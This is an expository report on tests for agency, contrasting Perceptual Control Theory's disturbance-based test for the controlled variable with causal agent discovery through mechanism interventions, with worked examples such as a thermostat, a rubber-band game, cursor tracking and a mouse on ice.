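# Disturbances to variables and interventions on mechanisms in tests for agency

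## Variables, mechanisms and feedback loops

A test for agency is an experiment that aims to establish whether a system pursues an outcome or merely happens to bring it about. Observation alone rarely shows which. In 1890 the psychologist William James compared iron filings that fly to a magnet with Romeo, who hurries to Juliet. An onlooker could describe both movements as goal-directed. Marken retells the comparison in *The Study of Living Control Systems* to present James's remedy, which is to interfere. A card between the filings and the magnet stops the filings for good, whereas Romeo goes over or around a wall that separates him from Juliet. James's remedy leaves open whether an experimenter should disturb a variable or change a mechanism.

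Each of the two answers has an experimental test. The test for the controlled variable comes from Perceptual Control Theory, an account of behaviour that William T. Powers developed from the 1950s onwards by applying engineering control theory to living things. The experimenter disturbs a variable and checks whether the system's actions cancel most of the effect the disturbance would otherwise have. The other test, causal agent discovery, is much newer. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (the function from what they observe to what they do) if their actions had different effects on the world. The experimenter therefore changes how the system's actions lead to outcomes and checks whether its policy changes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) applies this framework to the question of when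 several interacting components count as a single agent.

The two kinds of test come from separate literatures with separate vocabularies. Structural causal models provide most of the common language needed to compare them.

### A value and the rule that yields it

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, with one equation for each variable whose behaviour the model explains. Take a room with an electric heater on a timer. Let H be the heater's power in kilowatts and T the room's temperature in degrees Celsius, and suppose (the figures are invented) that

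H = S

T = 5 + 3H + E

S is the timer's setting, and E covers everything else that shifts the temperature from one evening to the next, such as the weather. With the heater off, the room sits at about 5 degrees, and each kilowatt adds 3. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, define such a model in general by four parts: exogenous variables, whose causes the model leaves out (here S and E); endogenous variables, which it explains (H and T); a function for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are the only source of randomness.

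The equations describe causation in one direction only. Rearranging T = 5 + 3H gives H = (T − 5)/3, which is false as a causal claim because warming the room with a stove does not make the timer raise the power. A causal graph shows the direction with an arrow, H → T.

On an evening when the heater runs at 3 kilowatts and E is zero, the temperature is 14 degrees. That is the value of T on that evening, and the equation is the rule that yields it. A better insulated room with a weaker heater might follow the rule T = 8 + 2H + E, which also gives 14 degrees at 3 kilowatts. Nobody could tell the two rooms apart from a thermometer reading that evening, but at 5 kilowatts the first would be at 20 degrees and the second at 18. A rule differs from a value in that it also covers occasions that never arise. The same distinction applies to the system whose purposes are in question. A person's action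 at a given moment is a value, and their decision rule determines what they would do in each situation they might meet.

The statistician Philip Dawid builds a related distinction into his notation in *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024). A variable A, which gives the value that occurred, has a companion F_A, which shows whether A took its natural course or somebody outside the system set it. Dawid also warns that many different pairs of a function and an error term produce the same distribution of an effect for every value of its cause, so data on the effect cannot single out one equation as the true one. For an experimenter, the rule for T is therefore best understood as the distribution of temperatures at each level of heating.

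### Hard and soft interventions

*Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an intervention as an "appropriately exogenous causal process". It need not involve human action, so a cold front can qualify as well as a person flipping a switch. Formally, an intervention on a variable replaces that variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged.

A hard intervention sets the variable to a fixed value. Suppose an air conditioner holds the room at 20 degrees whatever the heater does. The equation for T becomes T = 20, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(T = 20), and the arrow from H to T disappears. The timer works as before because its equation has not changed. A soft intervention replaces the variable's function with a new one, which may still depend on the old causes. Correa and Bareinboim's example is a policy that cuts smoking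 among people under 21 by 90 per cent. Peer pressure and other risk factors still influence who smokes, but each young person's probability of smoking falls to a tenth of what it was.

A stove that adds 4 degrees to the heated room regardless of everything else changes the equation from T = 5 + 3H + E to T = 9 + 3H + E. Only the intercept changes, and the heater's effect stays the same. This constant push is by definition a soft intervention, because it replaces one function of H and E with another.

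| What the experimenter does | Equation for T | Effect of one more kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | T = 5 + 3H + E | 3 degrees |
| Holds the room at 20 degrees | T = 20 | none |
| Adds a stove | T = 9 + 3H + E | 3 degrees |
| Fits a less efficient heater | T = 5 + 2H + E | 2 degrees |

Eberhardt and Scheines use income to make the same point in *Interventions and Causal Inference* (2007). If an experimenter gives someone an extra $10,000 a year, that person's income still depends on education and family background, but it no longer does if the experimenter sets the income outright.

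The distinction between hard and soft interventions therefore doesn't match the distinction between changing how the world works and pushing on a variable. Lighting the stove and making the heater less efficient are both soft interventions, because both change the equation for T, the first through its intercept and the second through its slope. The label also depends on which variables the modeller lists. If the stove's heat has its own variable, D, so that T = 5 + 3H + D + E, the same physical act of lighting the stove is the hard intervention do(D = 4), and the equation for T doesn't change.

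Older papers use other names. Eberhardt and Scheines call hard interventions "structural" and soft ones "parametric", and treat them as the ends of a continuum. Their structural interventions include the coin toss that assigns patients to a drug or a placebo, because the toss cuts treatment off from its usual causes even though it does not fix a single value. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, reserve "hard" for a single fixed value, so the coin toss would count as soft for them. Their narrower usage suits this comparison better, because holding a variable still affects a control system very differently from varying it at random. Correa and Bareinboim use a "regime indicator", a symbol attached to a variable to show that a new function has replaced its old one. They trace the device to Pearl (2000) and Dawid (2002).

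Hard and soft interventions let an experimenter learn different things. Holding the room at 20 degrees removes any influence of unmeasured causes on its temperature, so a shared hidden cause cannot explain why anything else still varies with the temperature. It also prevents the experimenter from discovering how the heater affects the room. A soft intervention preserves that information but leaves hidden common causes in place. Eberhardt and Scheines report that if there are no hidden common causes and the experimenter can intervene on several variables at once, one experiment with soft interventions is enough to work out the causal relations among N variables. With hard interventions, the corresponding bound is log₂(N) + 1 experiments, or four for eight variables. They see neither kind as stronger in general, because the ranking depends on the assumptions.

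None of this yet accounts for a system that can revise its own rule. If the household learns about the stove before anyone programs the timer, they may well choose a lower setting. If somebody secretly brings the stove in after the programming, the timer runs as planned and the room gets too warm. The equation for T changes in the same way in both cases. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) represents the difference by adding mechanism variables, whose values are the rules. An intervention made before anyone chooses a policy acts on a mechanism variable and can change the decision rules of those who choose afterwards. An intervention made later acts on an object-level variable, such as a temperature or a position, and leaves the decision rules unchanged. Mishra and colleagues therefore define hard and soft interventions separately for each level. "Soft" describes the form of the new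 equation, whereas "mechanism intervention" means that decision rules have had the opportunity to respond. Causal agent discovery depends on that opportunity, and the arrows between rules in its mechanised causal graphs show which rules respond to which.

### The negative feedback loop

The timer controls the heater regardless of how warm the room is. If a thermostat replaces the timer, the heater's power depends on the temperature, which already depends on the heater's power, so the arrows form a circle. As Marken stresses, input causes output at the same time as output causes input, so neither half of the circle explains the behaviour without the other.

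Cycles are awkward to handle in causal models. Eberhardt and Scheines assume that there is no feedback, as do Correa and Bareinboim. Kenton and colleagues permit cycles among mechanisms, where two agents' decision rules may depend on each other, but require the graph of object-level variables to be acyclic. This excludes a thermostat's loop, in which the temperature and the heater affect each other. Modellers can remove the cycle by giving each variable a time index, so that the temperature at one moment affects the heater at the next, and the heater affects the temperature after that. Control theorists more often keep the cycle and solve its equations together.

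In its simplest form the loop needs two equations:

q = k·o + d

o = G(r − q)

The top line describes the environment. The controlled variable q, here the room's temperature, is the sum of the system's contribution, ko, and the disturbance, d. The system's output is o, here the heater's power, and the environment turns each unit of it into k units of q; k is a simple case of what Marken calls the feedback function. The disturbance is the sum of all influences on q that do not depend on o. Influences that do depend on o are part of the feedback function. In the example, k is 3, and d is the sum of the 5 degrees of the unheated room, the effect of the weather and, if someone has brought in the stove, its effect too.

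The second line describes the system, which compares q with the reference value r, such as 20 degrees on the thermostat's dial, and multiplies the difference by the gain G to produce an output. With a gain of 1.5 kilowatts per degree, a room that is 2 degrees too cold gets 3 kilowatts of heating. Marken's own equations also contain a perceptual signal p, an internal quantity that represents q and has its own input function. The two-line version assumes that p equals q. Like Marken, it also simplifies all the functions to constant multipliers.

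A loop of this sort controls a variable only if its feedback is negative, which means that an error leads to output that reduces the error. In these symbols, k and G must have the same sign. If an experimenter reverses the sign of k and the system keeps its old G, each correction makes the error larger.

In Perceptual Control Theory, the reference value is inside the organism. In a rival application of control theory, which engineers and psychologists developed after the Second World War to study pilots and other operators, it is in the environment, as a target that the task imposes. Marken follows Powers in calling this a blunder when the aim is to understand the person, since a pilot's own r may differ from the one that the instructor has in mind. Anyone can set a thermostat's reference value by turning its dial, but Romeo has no such dial. An experimenter who studies him has no direct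 access to r or G and must work through the environment, by changing d or k in its equation.

In the test for the controlled variable, the experimenter changes the disturbance d and watches the output o. In causal agent discovery, the experimenter may change k, among other mechanisms, and looks for a change in the rule that produces o. The output can change while this rule stays the same. When the weather turns cold, for example, a thermostat raises the heater's power but still follows o = G(r − q) with the same G and r.

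James's example of the wall between Romeo and Juliet shows how easily a disturbance to a variable can be confused with an intervention on a mechanism. Marken counts the wall among the disturbances that Romeo overcomes. A crowd that carried Romeo back down the street would be a disturbance, because it would add to his distance from Juliet whatever steps he took. The wall stops steps straight ahead from reducing the distance but adds nothing to it. This amounts to setting k to zero for walking in that direction while leaving it intact for climbing. We cannot tell from Romeo's getting across whether he adopted a new decision rule or only took a new action under a rule that already provided for walls.

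## A person keeping a cursor on target: the test for the controlled variable

Powers's rubber-band demonstration needs two people, two identical rubber bands and a table with a dot marked on it. The players knot the bands together, and each hooks a finger through one of the free ends. One player, the controller, tries to keep the knot over the dot while the other, the experimenter, moves the opposite end slowly and smoothly. In *Do it yourself*, Runkel (2003) reports that the controller pulls back when the experimenter pulls back and moves inward when the experimenter moves inward, so the knot hardly moves.

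Someone who walked in now would probably think that the controller was copying the experimenter's hand. Runkel proposes two checks. In the first, the controller holds still while the experimenter's finger pulls six inches away from the dot, and the knot moves three inches. When the controller resumes the task, the same pull moves the knot only a tiny fraction of that distance. The second check uses a piece of cardboard to block part of the controller's view. Hiding the experimenter's hand should make no difference to the controller, but hiding the knot and the dot should make control much worse or end it.

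The controller, not the dot, determines the reference value. The controller can decide to keep the knot an inch to the left of the dot, or to move it slowly around the dot in a circle. In the second case, a pen in the controller's loop would leave what Runkel calls "a random mess" on the paper, even though the knot moved smoothly.

### The steps of the test

The test for the controlled variable turns this game into a procedure. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, takes the basic steps from an earlier account by Runkel. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, adds that the system must sense the variable. With the rubber bands, the experimenter would proceed as follows:

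1. Guess which variable the system controls, if possible as a formula. The distance from the knot to the dot is one such guess.
2. Work out how far a disturbance would move the variable if nothing opposed it. For a six-inch pull, the answer is three inches.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure what happens. The system must remain free to act on the variable, so gluing the knot to the table would not do.
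4. Compare the two distances. If the knot moves about as far as predicted, the guess was wrong and the experimenter returns to step 1.
5. Trace the missing movement to the system's output. If the controller's finger stops and the knot then moves the full three inches, the finger was responsible.
6. Block the system's view of the variable and see whether control fails.

If the knot moves exactly as far as physics predicts, Runkel rules out control of the knot. If it moves much less, he considers this a strong clue that the knot is controlled, but "not infallible", because there may be a simpler explanation for why it moved so little.

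A successful test also reveals the reference value. *Threads from CSGnet*, a tutorial on Perceptual Control Theory, defines this as the state at which the system's action no longer tends to change the variable. The tutorial also stresses that the test doesn't rely on a model of the organism's internal organisation. The experimenter still has to guess what the organism perceives, which for some tasks is the hardest part.

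### How much of the push should remain

The two equations of the feedback loop, q = k·o + d and o = G(r − q), show how much of a disturbance a control system should leave uncancelled. Substituting the expression for o into the equation for q gives

q = kG(r − q) + d

and collecting the terms in q gives

q = (kGr + d)/(1 + kG)

The corresponding output is

o = G(r − d)/(1 + kG)

Suppose a person uses a handle to keep a cursor at zero on a screen, so r = 0. Each unit of handle movement shifts the cursor by one unit (k = 1), and the person's gain G is 99. A disturbance of 10 units would shift the cursor by 10 if the hand stayed still. When the person tracks the target, the cursor position q is 10/100, or 0.1, and the handle position o is −9.9. The handle cancels 99 per cent of the disturbance. The last 0.1 remains because an error of that size, multiplied by the gain of 99, keeps the handle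 at −9.9.

The fraction of a disturbance that remains is 1/(1 + kG), so it depends only on the product kG, which engineers call the loop gain. Powers estimated that his practised participants typically had a loop gain with a magnitude of at least 30, which would leave at most about 3 per cent.

Solving the equations together assumes that the loop settles much faster than the disturbance changes. Solving them in turns, as if the person acted, looked at the result and acted again, can give absurd answers. A cursor at 10 would produce an output of −990, which would move the cursor to −980 and produce an output of 97,020. Because real hands take time to move, Powers lets the output go only a fraction of the way towards its newly computed value at each step. If the fraction is 1/(1 + kG), here one hundredth, the output reaches −9.9 in one step and stays there. If it is two hundredths, the output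 swings back and forth for ever.

### Tracking a cursor

Powers used a computer to record the same kind of behaviour precisely. A practised participant held a control stick and watched a cursor, a short bar of light that could move up and down a screen. Sixty times a second, the computer set the cursor's position to the sum of the stick's position and a disturbance, which was a slowly changing random number. The participant could see the cursor but could not sense the disturbance. Before each 60-second run, Powers kept the disturbance at zero and recorded where the participant held the cursor. This gave him the reference value without assuming that people had followed his instructions exactly.

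When Powers asked participants to keep the cursor level with the middle of the screen, it typically strayed by about 2 per cent of the full scale, while the handle's movements mirrored the disturbance. When he let them choose another position, they kept the cursor there equally well. He describes these results as typical of any practised person but doesn't state how many people took part.

A further experiment put four cursors on the screen, each with its own random disturbance. The handle moved all four at once, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. Each participant chose one cursor and held it steady. Powers identified the chosen cursor with a stability factor, which compares how much each cursor varied with how much it would have varied if the handle and the disturbance had acted on it independently. The factor is zero when the two amounts are equal and negative when the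 cursor varied less than expected. The controlled cursor typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. Participants could no longer control their chosen cursor when it was covered with cardboard, but covering the others had no effect.

In these experiments, the position of the controlled cursor normally had a correlation below 0.1 with both the handle and the disturbance, but the correlation between the handle and the disturbance was above 0.99 in absolute value. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) gives similar figures, about 0.1 and 0.995, for a version that readers could run on a home computer. These correlations look paradoxical because the disturbance could affect the person only through the cursor, yet a researcher who used correlation to look for the cause of the handle movements would discard the cursor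 as irrelevant.

The two loop equations explain only part of this pattern. They make the output an exact multiple of the error, so alone they would give a perfect correlation between cursor and handle. Powers's data suggested that the handle's position instead reflected the error accumulated over time, and a fluctuating quantity can be almost uncorrelated with its running total. Random variation in the person's movements also matters more for the cursor than for the handle, because the cursor's systematic movements are tiny.

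Marken fitted models to a single participant who used a mouse to keep a cursor on target for 60 seconds. The cursor's typical deviation was about 1 per cent of its possible range. A causal model, which treated the mouse's position as a linear response to the cursor's, accounted for 5 per cent of the variance in the mouse movements, or 12 per cent with a delay of 600 milliseconds. A control model with two adjustable numbers, a gain and a slowing factor, accounted for 99 per cent.

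In another of Marken's tasks, the cursor's colour indicated which of two targets the participant should move it to. Without a disturbance, the causal and control models both accounted for 91 per cent of the variance. When the computer also pushed the cursor, the causal model's share fell to 47 per cent and the control model's to 87 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the causal model, which received only the colour and not the cursor's position. It still illustrates why the test needs disturbances, since without them a system that responds to a colour can behave identically to one that controls a cursor.

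### Observers who miss the goal

*Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people could recognise control by watching it. Viewers saw a 32-second video of the rubber-band demonstration on a whiteboard, with pens through the loops so that both players left a trace. They had to guess what instruction the player on the left had received. None of the 102 people in the first study gave the right answer, which was to keep the knot over a dot. Some thought the player was copying the other person or doing the opposite, and others saw a drawing of a horse, a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. In an online study whose description mentioned the knot, 26 of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before (13 per cent) answered correctly.

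A third study directed some viewers' attention to the knot and others' to the pen. Five of 40 succeeded in the knot group and four of 39 in the pen group, so Willett and colleagues conclude that inattention was probably not the cause. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the knot group rated how much of the time they had watched the knot at an average of only 4.8 on a scale from 0 (none of the time) to 10 (all of the time).

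The researchers also built a computer model whose only goal was to keep the knot at a reference position. Its pen movements correlated at 0.98 with the player's, and it reproduced the supposed drawing without any goal of drawing or mirroring. The model matched the player best when its reference position was slightly away from the dot. Willett and colleagues attribute this offset to the player's viewing angle, from which the knot looked aligned with the dot when it was to one side. The player controlled the perceived position of the knot, as Perceptual Control Theory would predict.

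### The behavioural illusion

A close match between a control model and a person's movements can tell us surprisingly little about the person. When the loop gain kG is large, 1 + kG is almost the same as kG, and the equation for the output becomes

o ≈ (r − d)/k

G no longer appears, so the output depends on the disturbance, the reference value and the feedback function k, and hardly at all on how strongly the person reacts to errors. Any good controller with the same reference value would move the handle in nearly the same way. Marken's figure of 99 per cent is therefore strong evidence that his participant controlled the cursor, but weak evidence about the model's particular gain.

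Powers calls the resulting mistake a behavioural illusion. A researcher varies a stimulus, observes a regular response and takes the relation between them as a fact about the organism, when it mainly reflects the organism's surroundings. Powers's example is a bird with eyes fixed in its head that turns to follow a bug. The head's angle matches the bug's with great precision because of geometry, not because the response is finely calibrated. Turning the head by one degree shifts the bug's image exactly as much as one degree of movement by the bug. A bird that kept the image centred would show the same regularity even if its nervous system were irregular and changed over time.

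Powers demonstrated the illusion by changing the effect of the handle. A handle at position x now contributed Ax + Bx³ to the cursor's position. He chose the constants A and B so that a small movement near the centre had a third of the effect it had at the edges. Most participants noticed no change, and the cursor still strayed by only about 2 per cent. But the curve relating disturbance to handle position became the inverse of the cubic formula. A psychologist who didn't know about the formula might have reported the curve as a law of human motor response.

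The numerical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose k falls from 1 to 0.5, making the handle half as effective, while the person's gain stays at 99. The response to the same disturbance of 10 roughly doubles, from −9.9 to about −19.6. If the person's gain halves instead and k stays at 1, the response barely changes.

| Change | k | G | Cursor, q | Handle, o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99 | 0.1 | −9.9 |
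| Handle half as effective | 0.5 | 99 | 0.2 | −19.6 |
| Person half as responsive to errors | 1 | 49.5 | 0.2 | −9.8 |

The person's decision rule is o = G(r − q). Weakening the handle doubles the response to the disturbance but leaves this rule unchanged, while lowering the gain changes the rule but hardly alters the response. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the response alone whether the rule has changed. In principle, the experimenter could recover G by dividing the output by the error, but the errors here are only 0.1 or 0.2 units, and ordinary unsteadiness of the hand could easily hide them.

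The same reasoning applies to animals that work for food. In a fixed-ratio experiment, an animal receives one pellet for every n presses of a lever. If q is the rate at which pellets arrive and o is the rate of pressing, then q = o/n, so k = 1/n. Powers treats the animal as a controller of its food supply and predicts that it will press at a rate of n·r. An animal that keeps its supply at two pellets a minute (an invented figure) would press 20 times a minute when n is 10 and 40 times when n is 20. If the experimenter also added one free pellet every two minutes, the rate at n = 10 would fall from 20 to 15. At two free pellets a minute, the animal would stop pressing.

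Powers finds the predictions consistent with what is known about animals, which tend to press faster when each pellet requires more presses and to slow down when free food arrives. The predictions require no learning and no new decision rule, only that the animal control one variable at one reference value. An experimenter in causal agent discovery may change k in this way, so a new rate of pressing is not enough to show that an animal has adapted its policy.

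Researchers disagree about how many published findings are behavioural illusions. Marken and Shaffer (2018), in *The power law as behavioral illusion*, argue that one is the power law of movement, a regular relation between the speed of a movement and the curvature of its path. Researchers generally take the law to reflect the mechanisms that produce movement, and Marken and Shaffer were replying to critics who had defended that view. The algebra shows that such illusions are possible when the loop gain is high. Whether a particular finding is one depends on which variable, if any, the organism was controlling.

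### Objections to the test

A marble at the bottom of a bowl also resists pushes. It climbs the side while the push lasts and rolls back afterwards, but it has no purpose. Marken gives a ball in a bowl as an example of unintentional behaviour that ordinary cause and effect explains. A steep enough bowl can hold a marble as still as a practised person holds a cursor, so resistance alone cannot be the criterion.

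The marble fails the test if the experimenter carries out every step. A given push moves it as far as the experimenter would predict from its weight and the slope of the bowl alone. It passes the comparison in step 4 only if the experimenter forgets the bowl and calculates what would happen on a flat table. Steps 5 and 6 would then expose the error, because the marble has no separate output to hold still and no sensor to cover. Ruling out the marble this way requires the experimenter to know which forces are passive and which are the system's own output. That is easy with a computer screen but harder with a living body, because muscles and tendons are springy.

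Several variables can also pass the test together. Whenever the knot stays over the dot, the players' fingers also stay on opposite sides of it at equal distances, so disturbing the knot cannot show whether the controller wants to keep the knot in place or mirror the other person's hand. Blocking the controller's view with the cardboard can, because the first goal requires seeing the knot and the second requires seeing the other person's hand. It is harder to tell whether a person who keeps a cursor level with a target beside it is controlling the vertical distance between them or the angle of the line that joins them. Increasing the horizontal gap helps, since the same vertical error then produces a smaller angle. Where manipulations like this cannot distinguish the candidates, Marken recommends simulating each one and comparing the simulations with the person's behaviour.

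An experimenter can also make the opposite error and miss control that is present. Powers asked participants to keep some feature of the four-cursor display constant other than the position of a single cursor. Some kept two cursors level with each other while both moved up and down. Each cursor's position would have failed the test on its own, although the person had good control of the difference between them. Powers counted at least 16 features of this display that someone could control with the handle, one at a time. A failed test therefore rules out control of only the variable that the experimenter guessed.

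Runkel describes a game that gives practice in finding such variables. One player arranges four coins in a pattern and writes down its definition, and the other moves coins to discover the pattern. If a move breaks the pattern, the first player must correct the arrangement. If the pattern is a straight line, for example, pushing a coin off the line brings a correction, but sliding it along the line does not. The second player may claim success only when sure of three moves that will bring a correction and three that won't.

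According to Marken, researchers agree that baseball players running to catch a fly ball control something about how the ball appears to move, but they disagree about what it is. Some propose the vertical acceleration of the ball's image, others its vertical velocity, and others the straightness of the path it traces in the fielder's view. Dennis Shaffer and colleagues tested the last proposal in 2004 with dogs catching Frisbees, whose irregular flight would disturb a straight path. Video of the catches showed that the path did not stay straight, so Marken considers the proposal refuted.

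Shaffer's group then suggested that the catcher keeps the path straight in segments and changes its direction between them. Almost any path can be divided into short, nearly straight pieces, so this version must limit the number or timing of the segments before a disturbance could count against it.

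## A mouse on ice: identifying agents by changing mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues illustrate causal agent discovery with a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability c = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. (The paper's symbol for c is q, which this report already uses for the controlled variable.) The mouse has to choose before it can see where the cheese is.

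Three variables describe a trial. D is the mouse's choice, X is the square where it ends up, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The choice affects the position and the position affects the outcome, so the causal graph is D → X → U.

A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese happens to be on the left. Its chance is

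0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

For a mouse that goes left, the chance is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese should therefore go right. But a clockwork toy that can only go right gets the cheese just as often. Kenton and colleagues make the same point with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as effectively as any plug, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. To tell the mouse from the toy, an experimenter has to change p or c, make sure the mouse learns of the change (for example through repeated trials), and see whether it chooses differently.

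| Change | p | c | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice usually reverses the choice | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both of these changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Ice slightly more slippery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

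Going left becomes the better choice if the cheese is moved to the left or if the ice usually reverses the mouse's choice. Making the ice slightly more slippery (p = 0.6) lowers the chance of success, but right remains the better choice. A hungry mouse and a clockwork toy would both keep going right, so an experimenter who tried only this change would fail to identify the mouse as an agent.

The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2c − 1), so the best choice flips only when exactly one of the two probabilities crosses one half. An experimenter can work this out only by assuming that the mouse wants the cheese, which is what the experiment is supposed to establish. An experimenter who doesn't know what the mouse wants is safest trying extreme settings, such as ice that always reverses the choice.

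### Arrows between mechanisms

A mechanised causal model gives every object-level variable exactly one mechanism variable. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a plain-language account of the same work, calls the three mechanism variables in the mouse example the mouse's policy, the iciness and the cheese distribution. The iciness has the value p and the cheese distribution has the value c. The policy is the mouse's decision rule. Because the mouse observes nothing before it chooses, the rule is only a choice of side or a probability of going right.

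Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent. The physical law that relates altitude to air temperature, for instance, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. An agent breaks this assumption. If someone moves the cheese, c changes and the mouse's decision rule changes with it, so the graph must include an arrow from the cheese distribution to the decision rule.

This arrow runs against the order of events in a trial, since the mouse chooses before it reaches the cheese. But it doesn't involve backward causation, because the cheese distribution was in place before the trial began and the mouse had already learned about it.

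An experimenter can find the arrows by leave-one-out causal discovery. To check for an arrow from one variable, W, to another, V, the experimenter fixes all the other variables in the model, sets W to two different values in turn, and compares the resulting distributions of V. Any difference means that there is an arrow. Six variables allow for 30 possible arrows, and the mouse's graph contains seven:

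- D → X and X → U, between object-level variables;
- an arrow from each of the three mechanisms to the variable it governs;
- an arrow from the iciness to the decision rule, and another from the cheese distribution to the decision rule.

The method finds only direct effects because the experimenter holds everything else fixed. Sending the mouse left instead of right changes its chance of getting the cheese, but this difference disappears when the experimenter fixes the mouse's position, so D → U is not on the list.

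Ruling out an arrow requires every possible comparison, because a single successful one is enough to establish it. With c at 0.9, changing p from 0.75 to 0.6 doesn't reveal that the decision rule depends on the iciness, but changing it to 0.25 does. With c at 0.5, no change in p would reveal this dependence, because the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The full method tests all combinations of settings, but an experimenter with a real animal can try only a few, so failing to find an arrow is weaker evidence than finding one. Faster procedures exist, but according to Kenton and colleagues they usually require stronger assumptions.

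### What the mouse values for itself

The mouse's decision rule depends on both the iciness and the cheese distribution, but the mouse presumably cares about the cheese and not about which square it stands in. Kenton and colleagues separate ends from means by cutting causal links and checking which responses remain.

They cut the links with structural mechanism interventions. Such an intervention changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its direct object-level causes. For a variable V whose mechanism variable M takes the value m, this means that

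Pr(V | causes of V, do(M = m)) = Pr(V | do(M = m))

Setting p to 0.5 is a structural mechanism intervention on the mouse's position, because the mouse then has an even chance of ending up on either side whatever it chose. Setting c to 0.5 is the same kind of intervention on the cheese outcome, because the mouse then has an even chance of finding cheese wherever it ends up. These differ from Eberhardt and Scheines's structural interventions because the mouse has to know about them, so that its decision rule can respond.

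An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything that W directly affects.
2. V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut V off from everything that V directly affects.

The arrow from the cheese distribution to the decision rule meets both conditions. The cheese outcome U affects nothing else in the model, so it has no outgoing arrows to cut, and the mouse still switches sides when c falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If the experimenter then sets p to 0.5, the mouse's choice no longer affects its position. The chance of cheese is 0.5 for either choice, whatever the value of c, so the mouse has no reason to switch.

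The arrow from the iciness to the decision rule fails the first condition. Once c is 0.5, the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese. Its position mattered only as a means to the cheese, so the mouse stops adapting to the ice.

The second condition excludes cases where one mechanism responds to another for no purpose. Suppose the machine that puts out the cheese runs hotter at some settings than at others and partly melts the ice. The iciness then responds to the cheese distribution, so the arrow between them meets the first condition. But the ice would still melt if the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got the cheese, so the arrow is not terminal.

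### From arrows to agents

Algorithm 1 takes the results of the interventions, finds the arrows by leave-one-out discovery, and checks that they form a mechanised causal model. It stops with an error if they don't, for example because two mechanisms govern the same variable. It then tests each arrow between mechanisms against the two conditions. For the mouse, it returns the seven arrows and marks the one from the cheese distribution to the decision rule as terminal.

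Algorithm 2 turns this graph into a game graph, which shows each agent's decisions and the utilities that the agent tries to maximize. If a terminal edge runs from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, the algorithm labels V a decision and W a utility. It labels all other variables chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them.

The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, so Algorithm 2 labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable, and assigns D and U to one agent. For the clockwork toy, Algorithm 1 finds no arrows between mechanisms, so Algorithm 2 finds no agent.

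The labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position no longer affects anything in it. The arrow from the iciness to the decision rule then becomes terminal, and Algorithm 2 labels the position a utility. If the model includes the cheese but leaves out the choice, the position becomes the decision, because the mouse's distribution over the squares responds to where the cheese is.

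Kenton and colleagues accept this relativity and defend it with the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. They consider this reasonable because somebody did decide to produce that kind of thermometer.

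### The assumptions behind Theorem 1

Theorem 1 concerns systems that really are mechanised causal games, that is, systems in which some variables are agents' decisions and others are their utilities. If such a system satisfies five assumptions, Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 recovers its true game graph, with the correct arrows, labels and agents. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. **Separate agents have separate utilities.** Each agent has at least one decision that can affect something it values, its decisions and utilities form one connected group, and no two groups overlap.
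2. **Agents always choose the best decision rule.** After any change of mechanism, each agent does as well as it can in every situation it might face, given the other agents' rules. The mouse must notice every change and must prefer a 51 per cent chance of cheese to a 49 per cent chance.
3. **Agents break ties consistently.** When p is 0.5, the mouse may go either way, but moving the cheese must not make it switch.
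4. **Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.** No terminal edge may point to the mechanism of a variable that is not a decision.
5. **The experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on any variable.** They can make the ice always obey the mouse's choice, always reverse it or always carry the mouse left. They can also dictate the mouse's own decision rule.

Assumption 4 still allows some other mechanisms to depend on one another. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that chooses which content to recommend to a user by maximising predicted clicks. If the designers fit the prediction model to data on past users, a change in how people react to recommendations also changes how the system predicts clicks. The mechanism of the utility then changes, but not for the sake of any effect it has, so the arrow between the two mechanisms is not terminal.

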